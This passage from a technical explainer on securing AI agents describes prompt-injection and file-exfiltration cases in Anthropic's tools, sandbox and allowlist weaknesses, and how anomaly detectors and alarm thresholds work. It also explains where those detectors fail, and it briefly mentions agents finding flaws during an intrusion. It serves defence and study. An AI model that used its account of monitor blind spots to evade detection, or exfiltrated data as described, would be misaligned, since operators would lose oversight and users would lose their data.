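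Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked: a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach, and an egress control that blocked sending them to the outside address. Turning on a sandbox doesn't necessarily provide both. Claude Code's shell sandbox lets commands read most of the disk by default, so the operator has to make sure the credentials folder is blocked, with a separate rule for the agent's file tools. The sandbox also normally asks the user before connecting to a new domain, and an employee who has just pasted in a request to contact that domain may well approve it. A company can avoid this by using the setting that blocks unlisted domains without asking.

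The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. Anthropic's staff shared it on Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker to the thread to notice if an agent picked it up.

### The leak through an approved domain

Data leaked from Cowork through its egress allowlist. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that PromptArmor documented the leak two days after the research preview opened. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

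A hostile file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went to Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use its models. Cowork needs this API to run, so the API's address was on the allowlist. The proxy checked the address and, as configured, let the files through.

Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as a grant of every function the agent can reach at that domain, where it previously saw the list as a set of safe destinations. Suppose the accounts-payable assistant may connect to the bank's website to download statements. If the bank accepts payment orders at the same address, the allowlist also lets code in the sandbox submit one. Either a token that can only read statements or a proxy that allows only the download request would prevent the payment.

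Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that forwards a request to its API only if the request carries the session's own token. The proxy rejects an attacker's credential even though the destination is permitted. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

### What the guarantees depend on

If the sandbox, proxy and credentials are set up correctly, code in the sandbox can't read a file that nobody mounted, contact a host that the proxy blocks or reveal a password that never entered the session. These restrictions hold even if an attacker has complete control of the model, but they don't make permitted actions safe. A hijacked assistant can still ruin every file in a folder it is allowed to write to, or send a supplier's contract to any address it is allowed to email.

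The guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through the controls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) sets this condition for sandboxing in general, and it resembles Anderson's rule that a reference monitor must run on every access. Configuration mistakes can quietly break the guarantee. For example, if Claude Code's shell sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox. An operator who needs the sandbox has to change this setting so that the commands fail instead.

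The isolation software must also be sound. In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable, and the weak point was the allowlist proxy it wrote itself. Companies that build their own agents may find the same, because a new proxy has had far less testing than a hypervisor that attackers have studied for years. A capable agent may also find flaws without an attacker's help, as OpenAI's agents did on their way to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

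Finally, no trusted program outside the sandbox may act on the agent's output without checking it. If the assistant can write to a folder from which the bank's software collects payment files each night, it can put a fraudulent file there without leaving the sandbox, and the software will send the money. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that his researchers found seven sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, all involving trusted software outside the sandbox. His company sells protection against such problems, but Anthropic has reported similar ones. By January 2026 it had received three reports of Claude Code processing material from a project folder before the user had said whether to trust the folder, and Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

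NVIDIA's red team would prohibit agents from changing their own configuration files anywhere on the computer, even with the user's approval, because some of those files contain commands that later run outside the sandbox.

### When isolation hides the session

Companies often install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's actions. The virtual machine that isolates Claude from the rest of the computer also keeps the security software out, so the software can detect only a single process, not what happens inside it.

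An intruder could also benefit from this. Somebody who altered the files from which Cowork's virtual machine starts could run their own code where the host's security software can't inspect it by default. Elastic's *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* detection rule checks every five minutes for unexpected changes to those files.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but acknowledges that retrieving logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. It also tells companies that depend on endpoint software to account for the gap before they adopt the product. The National Cyber Security Centre is stricter and says an organisation shouldn't deploy an agent whose actions it can't monitor.

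An operator can recover some visibility by having the program around the model log each tool call and the egress proxy log each connection. However, a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic records which hosts a session contacted but not what it sent them. In the Cowork leak, such a proxy would have logged only connections to Anthropic.

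## How does a detector recognise an abnormal session?

A log of tool calls lets an operator reconstruct what an agent did. To stop a session while it is still running, the operator also needs an anomaly detector that scores the log as it grows. Security researchers have designed such detectors for ordinary computers since the 1980s, and detectors for agents reuse many of the same ideas.

### Profiles of users and programs

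In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed searching a computer's audit records for abnormal patterns of use. The system would keep a statistical profile of each user's habits and report departures from it. For example, somebody leaking documents might log in at odd hours or send data to a printer they had never used. The operator wouldn't need to know the method of attack in advance. One of the statistical models Denning suggested estimates how likely each type of event is to follow the previous one.

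Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied a similar idea to programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded short sequences of system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, while programs such as the mail server sendmail worked normally. They then counted the sequences in a new run that were missing from this collection. Several known attacks produced unfamiliar sequences, even though the team ignored the calls' arguments and timing.

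An agent's tool calls are like system calls in that code outside the model can record every one. But the mail program sendmail runs the same code each time, while an agent chooses its calls to suit each request, so two harmless sessions of the same agent can have little in common.

### What a detector can observe

A detector for the accounts-payable assistant could use seven kinds of signal:

| Signal | Something unusual in the accounts office | What it can miss |
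|---|---|---|
| Order of tool calls | A payment with no supplier lookup before it | A payment to the wrong account in the usual order |
| Arguments | A bill for ten times the supplier's usual amount | A small overcharge |
| Origin of the data | An account number copied from an invoice | A false entry in the supplier register |
| Volume | Forty emails in one session | One email that contains every salary |
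| Timing | Payments on a day when the company never pays bills | Fraud during the normal payment run |
| Stated reasoning | A plan to change a supplier's bank details, which the clerk never requested | A harmful action with a plausible explanation |
| Internal activations | A shift in the model's internal state after it reads an attachment | A harmful request from the clerk |

A gateway, a program that passes calls between the agent and its tools, can record everything needed for the first five. Stated reasoning is available only if the agent's developer logs it, and activations are available only to someone who can inspect the model while it runs.

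Companies already monitor the timing and volume of employees' activity, but they can't apply the same norms to agents. An employee who logs in at 3 am may deserve a second look, while an agent may legitimately work all night and contact dozens of services within seconds, as TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* (2026) points out. Its author works for Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics.

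The detector also has to link each record to the agent that produced it. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), a software company's security chief describes AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may have the network traffic from such a session but be unable to tell which agent generated it, particularly if another process created the agent for a single job.

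### A transition model for the accounts office

The simplest useful detector estimates how often each tool follows each of the others. Suppose the assistant has called `read_file` 500 times in past sessions. If `lookup_supplier` came next 350 times and `send_email` came next ten times, the detector gives those transitions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.02.

The surprise of a transition with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A transition that happens half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The detector adds up the surprise over a run of calls:

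| Normal run | Probability | Surprise | Suspicious run | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` → `read_file` | 0.6 | 0.74 | `read_email` → `read_file` | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| `read_file` → `lookup_supplier` | 0.7 | 0.51 | `read_file` → `send_email` | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| `lookup_supplier` → `pay_invoice` | 0.8 | 0.32 | `send_email` → `send_email` | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| Total | | about 1.6 bits | Total | | about 13.0 bits |

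The suspicious run could be the salary leak, in which the assistant opens a file and immediately emails its contents to two strangers. The detector flags the run if the total is above a threshold the operator chose.

A session's total surprise grows with its length, because every transition adds some. At the normal run's average of 0.52 bits each, 25 ordinary transitions add up to about 13 bits, as much as the two suspicious ones. Dividing by the number of transitions corrects for length but can hide a short attack. If a session contains 98 ordinary transitions and the two suspicious ones, its average rises only from 0.52 to 0.64 bits. A detector can avoid both problems by scoring only the last few calls at a time, much as Forrest's team compared short sequences.

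The second problem is that a transition that has never happened before has an estimated probability of zero and infinite surprise, so every new but harmless sequence would set off an alarm. A common correction is to add one to every count. After `read_file`, the next event can be any of the five tools or the end of the session, so an unseen transition would get a probability of 1/506, or about 9 bits of surprise.

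Neither correction helps the detector catch the hostile invoice. The calls come in the usual order and only the account number is wrong, so the run still scores 1.6 bits.

The detector can catch this payment only if it also checks the arguments of each call. Suppose one past payment in 1,000 went to an account other than the one `lookup_supplier` had just returned. Counting this mismatch as another event adds about 10 bits, for a total of about 11.5. A policy check is better for this fraud because it blocks the payment outright. A detector is more useful where nobody has written a rule. The policy checks allowed a supplier to charge £9,000 for £900 of work, but a detector that compared the bill with the supplier's past ones could flag it.

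### Agent-Sentry: learning from harmless and hostile sessions

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-SENTRY*, combine the order of calls with the origin of their arguments. Their system only evaluates calls that change something, such as payments and emails, because calls that retrieve information leave the outside world as it was. It learns as follows:

1. The developer collects traces of harmless sessions and of successful prompt injections.
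2. For each action in a trace, the system records which retrieval tools came before it and how it was ordered relative to other actions.
3. It also records whether each argument came from the user's request or from an earlier tool result. It finds the source by matching text, with special handling for formats such as bank account numbers and email addresses.
4. It discards the particular names and amounts, which leaves a general pattern called an execution flow. Paying two different bills in the same way gives the same flow.
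5. It sorts the flows into three graphs. One holds flows found only in harmless sessions, another holds flows found only in attacks, and the third holds ambiguous flows found in both.

When the agent proposes an action, Agent-Sentry compares the current flow with the graphs. It allows the action if the flow has occurred only in harmless sessions and blocks it if the flow has occurred only in attacks. If the flow is ambiguous or new, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

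This judge receives the user's original request, the sequence of tool calls so far and the proposed call. It doesn't receive the emails, files or web pages the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't reach it directly. However, the judge also can't check a payment against the invoice.

Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 6,733 unique traces, which they built by extending AgentDojo's four environments. Of these, 1,455 were harmless and 5,278 contained attacks. The table gives averages over the four environments:

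| Version | Harmless traces allowed | Attack traces not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Intent check alone | 91.0% | 19.0% |
| Graphs from 50% of the traces, plus intent check | 79.6% | 7.5% |
| Graphs from 90% of the traces, plus intent check | 92.1% | 8.9% |
| Graphs from all the traces, plus intent check | 94.6% | 9.5% |

The full system therefore blocks just over 90% of attacks, and the graphs halve the number that get past the intent check. But every version was tested on all the traces, including those it had learned from, so the 50% version gives a better idea of how the system copes with new behaviour. If that version allowed 94.6% of the harmless traces it had learned from, the same rate as the full system, it must have allowed only about 65% of the other harmless traces. An accounts office that changed its procedures could find the assistant blocked quite often.

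Learning from more traces also let slightly more attacks through. As the system learned from more harmless sessions, some flows it had associated only with attacks also appeared in ordinary work. These flows moved to the ambiguous graph, so the intent check had to judge them.

The results were worst where harmless and hostile work look most alike. The full system let through 13.2% of attacks in banking and 18.6% in Slack, compared with 2.3% in travel and 3.8% in the office workspace. In banking, 61.6% of traces went to the intent check, probably because ordinary banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, and an attack through a hostile bill relies on the same steps.

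The researchers then ran live agents on AgentDojo and compared Agent-Sentry with two of the systems that enforce rules outside the model:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 47.7% | 4.0 seconds |
| Progent | 73.2% | 5.4% | 4.3 seconds |
| Agent-Sentry | 76.3% | 3.7% | 7.9 seconds |
| CaMeL | 37.1% | 0.0% | 26.6 seconds |

Agent-Sentry, which uses learned patterns, kept about 98% of the undefended agent's task completion but took nearly twice as long. CaMeL, which uses fixed rules, stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks, so an operator who can't tolerate a single fraudulent payment might still choose it. The comparison comes from a team testing its competitors, and its description names the model as GPT-4o in one place and GPT-5-mini in another.

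### TraceAegis: checking the order and then the meaning

Agent-Sentry needs examples of attacks, but TraceAegis (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, *TRACEAEGIS*, 2025) builds its profile from normal traces alone. It uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls recorded in a gateway's logs, so a company can apply it to an agent whose prompts and reasoning are confidential.

One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can consult these in either order. A model that memorised whole sequences would treat the less common order as unusual. TraceAegis avoids this by splitting each trace into smaller units:

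1. It arranges the tools in levels according to how they follow one another in past traces. Recording the symptoms and analysing them are on the first two levels, and the departments share a level because their order can vary.
2. It splits each trace along these levels. The patient's visit becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred. From patients with knee and arm pain, it might derive the rule that either symptom leads to orthopaedics.

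TraceAegis first checks whether each unit of a new trace has occurred before. If any has not, it flags the trace as structurally abnormal. Otherwise, it checks whether the trace meets the conditions. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace passes the first check but fails the second.

The same method should work on the hostile invoice. The structural check would allow the session, because looking up a supplier and then paying is a familiar unit. But if past traces had produced the condition that the account paid must match the one the lookup returned, the second check would flag the payment, which scored only 1.6 bits in the transition model.

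The researchers built a benchmark with the hospital agent and an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each has 1,300 normal traces, 150 with malicious sequences that don't occur in the normal traces, and 150 with familiar sequences whose content is wrong. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught):

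F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis scored 0.965 for the hospital and 0.932 for purchasing. DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.850 and 0.842. The paper's introduction appears to swap the two TraceAegis scores, giving 0.93 for the hospital and 0.96 for purchasing. TraceAegis helped most with familiar sequences whose content was wrong. In the hospital tests, it caught 148 of the 150 such sequences, compared with 113 for DeepSeek-V3 alone.

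Splitting the traces into levels matters more than the summarised conditions do. The hospital score fell to 0.756 without the levels, because the rules mixed up visits to several departments, and to 0.908 without the conditions. The choice of language model also matters, since the purchasing score was only 0.739 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

The reported precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if about half the test traces were abnormal. In the hospital tests with DeepSeek-V3, that means roughly ten false alarms in 300 normal traces. In a real hospital, a far smaller share of sessions would be abnormal, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

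Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The agent works through five stages, from collecting context to writing a report. A red team altered the order of the stages or the content of a step, and TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 anomalies. This is good evidence that it works outside a benchmark, although the researchers give no false-positive rate for the company's ordinary sessions.

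### Finding the step that went wrong

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to identify the first faulty step in a session. This would help whoever has to find out where a flagged session of 100 calls went wrong. A program could also use the information to return the agent to the step before the error instead of restarting the task.

TrajAD checks the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and their results for three types of error. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or calls a tool incorrectly. In an inefficient process, it reaches the goal with needless steps, such as a loop. In an unwarranted continuation, it carries on when the task is impossible or already complete. For example, an assistant might pay a bill again after receiving the bank's confirmation of the first payment.

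The researchers needed thousands of traces with a known faulty step, so they made them from correct ones:

1. They took a trace of a correctly completed task and chose a step, usually near the middle.
2. They inserted an error there, such as a wrong argument or a pointless detour.
3. A language model wrote the rest of the trace as if the agent had carried on from the error.
4. The program recorded the step with the inserted error as the correct answer.

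This produced 63,484 traces, half of them normal, from 13 tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and web navigation. Human reviewers checked 500 of the traces and agreed with the recorded step in 94.5% of cases. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the traces.

TrajAD reached an F1 score of 81.8% on traces that it had not trained on. In 53.8% of cases, it also identified the exact step where the error occurred and gave a roughly correct description of the error. The same small model without this training scored 5.5% on this second measure, and none of the untrained models reached 10%. The measure includes the description because models could often guess the step's number without recognising the error.

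A larger model with eight billion parameters did slightly worse after the same training, so size was not the main obstacle. Unfamiliar tasks were a bigger one. When trained without any data from tasks in simulated physical environments, TrajAD still detected errors in those tasks well, with an F1 score of 83.1%, but it identified the exact step in only 38.3% of cases.

These figures concern ordinary mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not train TrajAD on prompt injections, and an agent that competently carries out a fraudster's instructions may make none of the errors TrajAD detects. Even when TrajAD correctly identifies the step where the agent went wrong, returning to the previous step can't reverse a payment that has already been sent.

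### Google's commercial detector

In September 2026 Google introduced a detector called Agent Anomaly Detection for companies that build agents on its cloud platform. It is in private preview, which means that customers have to apply for access. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes two main stages and a third for closer inspection:

1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan all sessions and pick out unusual ones.
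2. A language model reads each of these sessions in full, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. Where a case needs it, a further analysis examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

This arrangement saves money because the language model reads only a small part of the traffic. However, the model never reads a harmful session that the first stage classifies as ordinary. If the first stage compares the order of tool calls but not their arguments, it could miss a payment to the wrong account when the calls are in the usual order.

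Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent with a tool for listing a company's stock. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit rule. The first stage flags the number and repetition of the calls, and the second identifies them as systematic copying of the catalogue. The resulting report rates the finding as critical, with a probability of 95%.

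The same calls might come from an employee doing an annual stocktake. The language model reads the conversation, which may show whether the calls are legitimate, but only if the user has explained the purpose. Google is working on a way for customers to describe what counts as abnormal in their business and test that description on past sessions.

The detector works from copies of the logs and doesn't delay the agent, so a harmful call can finish before the verdict arrives. An application can still use the verdict to block later calls. The detector covers tool misuse, abuse of privileges, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of resources. Companies must log the full text of prompts and responses to use it, so sensitive documents that the agent reads may be logged too. Google's overview gives no error rates, so outsiders can't compare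 the detector with the research systems.

### Signals from inside the model

All these detectors detect a change of purpose from what the agent writes or does. The change may be detectable earlier, in the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. *Get my drift?* (2025), by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, cited by Sequeira and colleagues, compares activations before and after the model reads outside text. If the assistant opens a hostile invoice while working on the clerk's request, the difference may show that it has taken on another task. A detector could then raise an alarm before the assistant proposes a payment. Another system, Attention Tracker, uses the model's internal attention patterns to identify hostile text, without running the model a second time.

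Most companies can't use these methods with the leading commercial models, because they reach GPT-5 or Claude through a service that returns only text. Sequeira's team gives this as a reason for building a detector that relies on traces. The model's developer, or a company that runs a model on its own computers, doesn't have this problem.

A detector also can't determine from activations whether an action is harmful. If a dishonest clerk asks the assistant to pay a friend, the assistant can do so without departing from its task. But an honest supplier's request to split a bill might legitimately change what the assistant is doing.

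### Rare sessions are usually harmless

A company may pay a new supplier, refund a customer or correct an old mistake only a few times a year. A detector that looks for rare sessions will flag all of these, even though they are legitimate work.

Even a detector that looks specifically for dangerous activity can flag many harmless sessions. Snowflake, a data-platform company, tested one on its own agents' sessions. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports that reviewers confirmed only 21 of the 610 flagged sessions they examined as dangerous. They classed 561 as authorised engineering and security work, and the other 28 were possible detections or needed more context. Many of the harmless sessions involved permission checks or security reviews, which can use the same commands as an attack. To tell the difference, the reviewers had to consult the original request and evidence of authorisation.

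Snowflake has since described a two-stage detector for harmful requests and for agents that exceed their task. Its *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* reports that more context improved the detector's accuracy in internal tests. In the accounts office, useful context might include the clerk's request, the purchase order and a note that the company has just hired a new supplier.

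Conversely, a detector can miss harmful behaviour because it is common. If a supplier has been overcharging since before the company installed the detector, the inflated bills are part of the normal pattern. An attacker may also imitate normal behaviour, so a low score does not prove that a session is safe.

### Baselines take time and go out of date

A detector compares each new session with a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour. Specialists from Amazon's cloud business AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning their detection rules, and to start with the highest-risk agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* points out that these agents are running while the data is collected. During that period, the company depends on its policy checks and other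 limits.

A 30-day baseline may also miss infrequent work, such as a tax bill that the accounts-payable assistant pays every three months. If a baseline of 600 payments includes none of a particular type, that type could still make up to about 0.5% of normal payments, at 95% confidence. The first few payments of that type would look like anomalies.

Normal behaviour also changes after the baseline is complete. AWS lists model updates, revised prompts, and new tools and data sources among the causes. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends keeping a separate profile for each agent and updating it continually. AWS's *Agentic security* calls these profiles "living baselines".

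Updating a baseline can weaken the detector. Suppose the developer tells the accounts-payable assistant to email suppliers whenever an invoice lacks a reference number, and `send_email` now follows `read_file` 20% of the time instead of 2%. With the old baseline, many of these harmless emails would trigger alarms. After an update, the surprise of that transition falls from 5.6 bits to 2.3, which lowers the score for the salary leak from 13.0 to about 9.7, so a detector with a threshold of 10 would now miss it. Automatic updates can also make gradually worsening behaviour look normal, so someone needs to check why behaviour has changed before updating the baseline.

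Surveys suggest that companies are unsure how well they establish baselines for agents. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, questioned 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly half said their organisation was not at all effective at establishing and maintaining these baselines, while about two in five rated it very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* adds that 87% described behavioural baselining in general as mostly or fully in operation, so having a system for employees evidently doesn't mean that it works for agents. VentureBeat compared products around the RSAC 2026 security conference and found no vendor that had announced a ready-made baseline for agents.

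### Agents with no narrow norm

The accounts-payable assistant is a favourable case because its work is narrow. Sequeira's team designed Agent-Sentry for similarly specialised agents, such as a bank's customer assistant, and excluded general-purpose ones such as Alexa.

The transition model works less well for an agent with a broad range of tasks. Suppose a general office assistant has 100 tools and, over all its tasks, each is equally likely to come next. Every transition then has a surprise of 6.6 bits, and any run of three transitions scores about 20. The suspicious run in the accounts office scored 13.0 bits, which is lower than the score for this assistant's ordinary work. Real assistants' tool calls are more predictable than this, but the more varied their tasks are, the less a single baseline for all of them helps to detect abnormal sessions.

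One remedy is to compare a session only with others that had a similar request. Booking a trip and preparing a tax return would then have separate baselines. This requires enough past examples of each kind of task, and the detector has to classify a new request correctly to choose the right baseline. For a request that nobody has made before, the detector has to fall back on a check like Agent-Sentry's, which compares the action with what the user asked for.

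### How far the test results carry over

The benchmarks cover a small range of agents. Agent-Sentry's traces all come from the four environments in AgentDojo, and TraceAegis's benchmark contains two agents that its authors built. TrajAD's collection is much larger, but its errors are artificial. The three systems also weren't tested on a common benchmark. Sequeira's team discussed TraceAegis but compared its own system only with the two trace- or policy-based defences whose code was public. The published scores therefore don't show which detector is best.

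Research on agent security has mostly dealt with problems other than recognising abnormal sessions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with hostile inputs such as prompt injections, and only 4.7% with vulnerabilities in the agent's actions, such as tool misuse and sandbox escapes. Papers on attacks outnumbered those on defences by 3.9 to 1. A company will therefore learn more about how often a detector would interrupt its agent by running the detector on a few weeks of its own logs, with automatic stopping switched off, than from published detector scores.

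## When is an alarm strong enough to stop a session?

Once an operator moves a detector from old logs to live sessions and lets it stop them, each false alarm interrupts someone's work. The operator has to decide how likely a compromise must be to justify stopping a session, and that depends on how often the detector's alarms are right.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a month and attackers take over 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision would be about 0.9%.

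In general, if b is the share of sessions that are compromised, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Catching every compromised session would hardly help. With 10 correct alarms instead of 9, precision in the first row would rise only to 1.0%.

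People tend to leave out b when they judge such cases by intuition, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to computer security. Its example is a small network that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would have to raise no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At one per 1,000, only about 2% would be right. The anomaly detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Those detectors are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to agents.

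Good limits make each alarm less likely to indicate a real takeover. If 1% of sessions contain an injection and 0.2% of injections work, as in the earlier estimate for Claude Opus 5, attackers take over 2 sessions in 100,000 instead of 10, and the same detector's precision falls to about 0.2%. Precision rises when one working attack text spreads, reaching 35% if the text compromises 600 of the 100,000 sessions. An operator that has just confirmed one attack should therefore take the next alarm more seriously than the first.

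False alarms also affect the people who answer them. Axelsson concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. In the first row of the table, about 99% of warnings are false. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships.

### Weighing a needless stop against the harm

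A detector with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful if acting on its alarms is cheap. Let p be the probability that a flagged session is compromised. Let C be the cost of interrupting a harmless session, and H the harm that stopping a compromised one averts. Acting on the alarm wastes C with probability 1 − p, and ignoring it costs H with probability p. The operator should act if

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

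Suppose an attack on the accounts-payable assistant would cost $2,000. Pausing the session while a clerk checks it costs $5, so a pause is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 5/2,005, or 0.25%. Ending the session costs $500, because somebody has to work out which bills the assistant paid and redo the rest, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 500/2,500, or 20%.

The 0.9% alarm therefore justifies pausing a session but not ending it. Over the month, either response would avert $18,000 of harm, but pausing every flagged session would waste about $5,000, while ending every one would waste about $500,000. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, ending every flagged session would waste only about $5,000, and the operator could reasonably end them automatically.

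H should include only harm that the operator can still prevent. If the money has already gone and the assistant has nothing left to do, H is close to zero. H also depends on the next call. If the assistant is about to pay $100,000, the threshold for ending the session falls to 0.5%, so the 0.9% alarm is enough to end it.

The calculation also assumes that the clerk recognises an attack when the session pauses. At five minutes each, 1,009 checks take 84 hours a month, and only 9 of them involve a real attack. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A clerk who did no better would avert about $2,400 of the $18,000, less than the pauses cost. To break even, the clerk would have to recognise about 28% of attacks. The testers had no warning that a command was suspicious, so a clerk who gets an alarm with an explanation may well do better, at least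 until repeated false alarms make them less attentive.

Research on ordinary computer security addresses the same problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

### Graded responses

An operator can set a separate threshold for each response, based on what that response costs when the alarm is false. The third row below assumes that removing two tools from a harmless session costs $50.

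| Response | Cost if the session is harmless | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Record the alarm and carry on | Almost nothing | Any probability |
| Pause until a clerk has checked | $5 | 0.25% |
| Withdraw `send_email` and `pay_invoice` | $50 | 2.4% |
| End the session | $500 | 20% |

These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. To choose between two responses, the operator compares the extra cost with the extra harm averted. Suppose the clerk recognises 70% of attacks. Ending a compromised session then averts $600 more on average than pausing it, while ending a harmless one costs $495 more. Immediate termination is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the session is compromised exceeds 495/1,095, or 45%. The alarm with 47% precision just passes. If the clerk never missed an attack, pausing would always be better. But if an alarm fires at 3 a.m., there may be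 no clerk on duty, and a pause that lasts until 9 a.m. costs much more than $5.

Deciding whether to stop a session requires the probability that an alarm is an attack, but most detectors produce a score. The salary leak's 13.0 bits measure how rare that run of calls is in normal work, not how much more often it occurs in attacks. An operator can estimate the probability by having people check past alarms with similar scores, but confirmed attacks are so rare that the estimate will be rough. If reviewers check 100 such alarms and find no attacks, the true share could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, which is well above the threshold for a pause.

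### Evidence from several calls

The sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald during the Second World War, can be used to evaluate the evidence from a session as each call arrives. After each call, the detector calculates how many times likelier that call is in a compromised session than in a harmless one. The product of these ratios so far is Λ. The detector classifies the session as compromised if Λ reaches an upper threshold, classifies it as harmless if Λ falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues to the next call. For a false-positive rate α and a miss rate β, the upper threshold is about (1 − β)/α and the lower one about β/(1 − α).

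The cost rule p > C/(C + H) is the same as requiring the odds of a compromise to exceed C/H. The odds after the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by Λ. With 10 compromised sessions in 100,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a pause needs a Λ of about 25 and termination needs about 2,500.

Suppose that emailing somebody straight after opening a file is 20 times as common in compromised sessions, and that each further email in a row is 30 times as common:

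| Call | Ratio | Λ | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First `send_email` after `read_file` | 20 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Second `send_email` | 30 | 600 | 5.7% |
| Third `send_email` | 30 | 18,000 | 64% |

The first email doesn't justify any action, the second justifies a pause, and the third justifies ending the session. However, multiplying the ratios treats each email as independent evidence. If the clerk has asked the assistant to send reminders to 40 suppliers, all 40 emails have the same innocent explanation, and a detector with no record of the request will soon calculate a probability of attack close to 1.

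Checking repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per call and the errors are independent, a harmless session of 100 calls has a 63% chance of setting it off at least once. To interpret a published false-positive rate, readers need to know whether it applies to each call or to a whole session.

*E-valuator* (2025) controls the false-positive rate for the whole session. It converts the scores that any checking model gives to a partial trace into a running ratio like Λ. In a successful run, the expected value of that ratio stays at 1 however long the run lasts. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains. For a false-positive rate of 0.01% per session, the threshold is 10,000, which the ratio passes at the third email in the example.

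In practice, the method has to estimate the true ratio from labelled runs, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. In tests on six datasets and three agents, *E-valuator* controlled false alarms better than the checking model's raw scores did, and detected more of the unsuccessful runs. *Learn then Bet* (2026) also includes the required error rates in the monitor's training and provides bounds on both false interventions and missed detections. It uses the same traces for learning and calibration, which could help an operator with few labelled sessions.

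### CUSUM

Wald's lower threshold is a poor fit for agents. A session can be harmless for 50 calls and then go wrong when the assistant opens a hostile invoice, so no amount of good behaviour should end the monitoring. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

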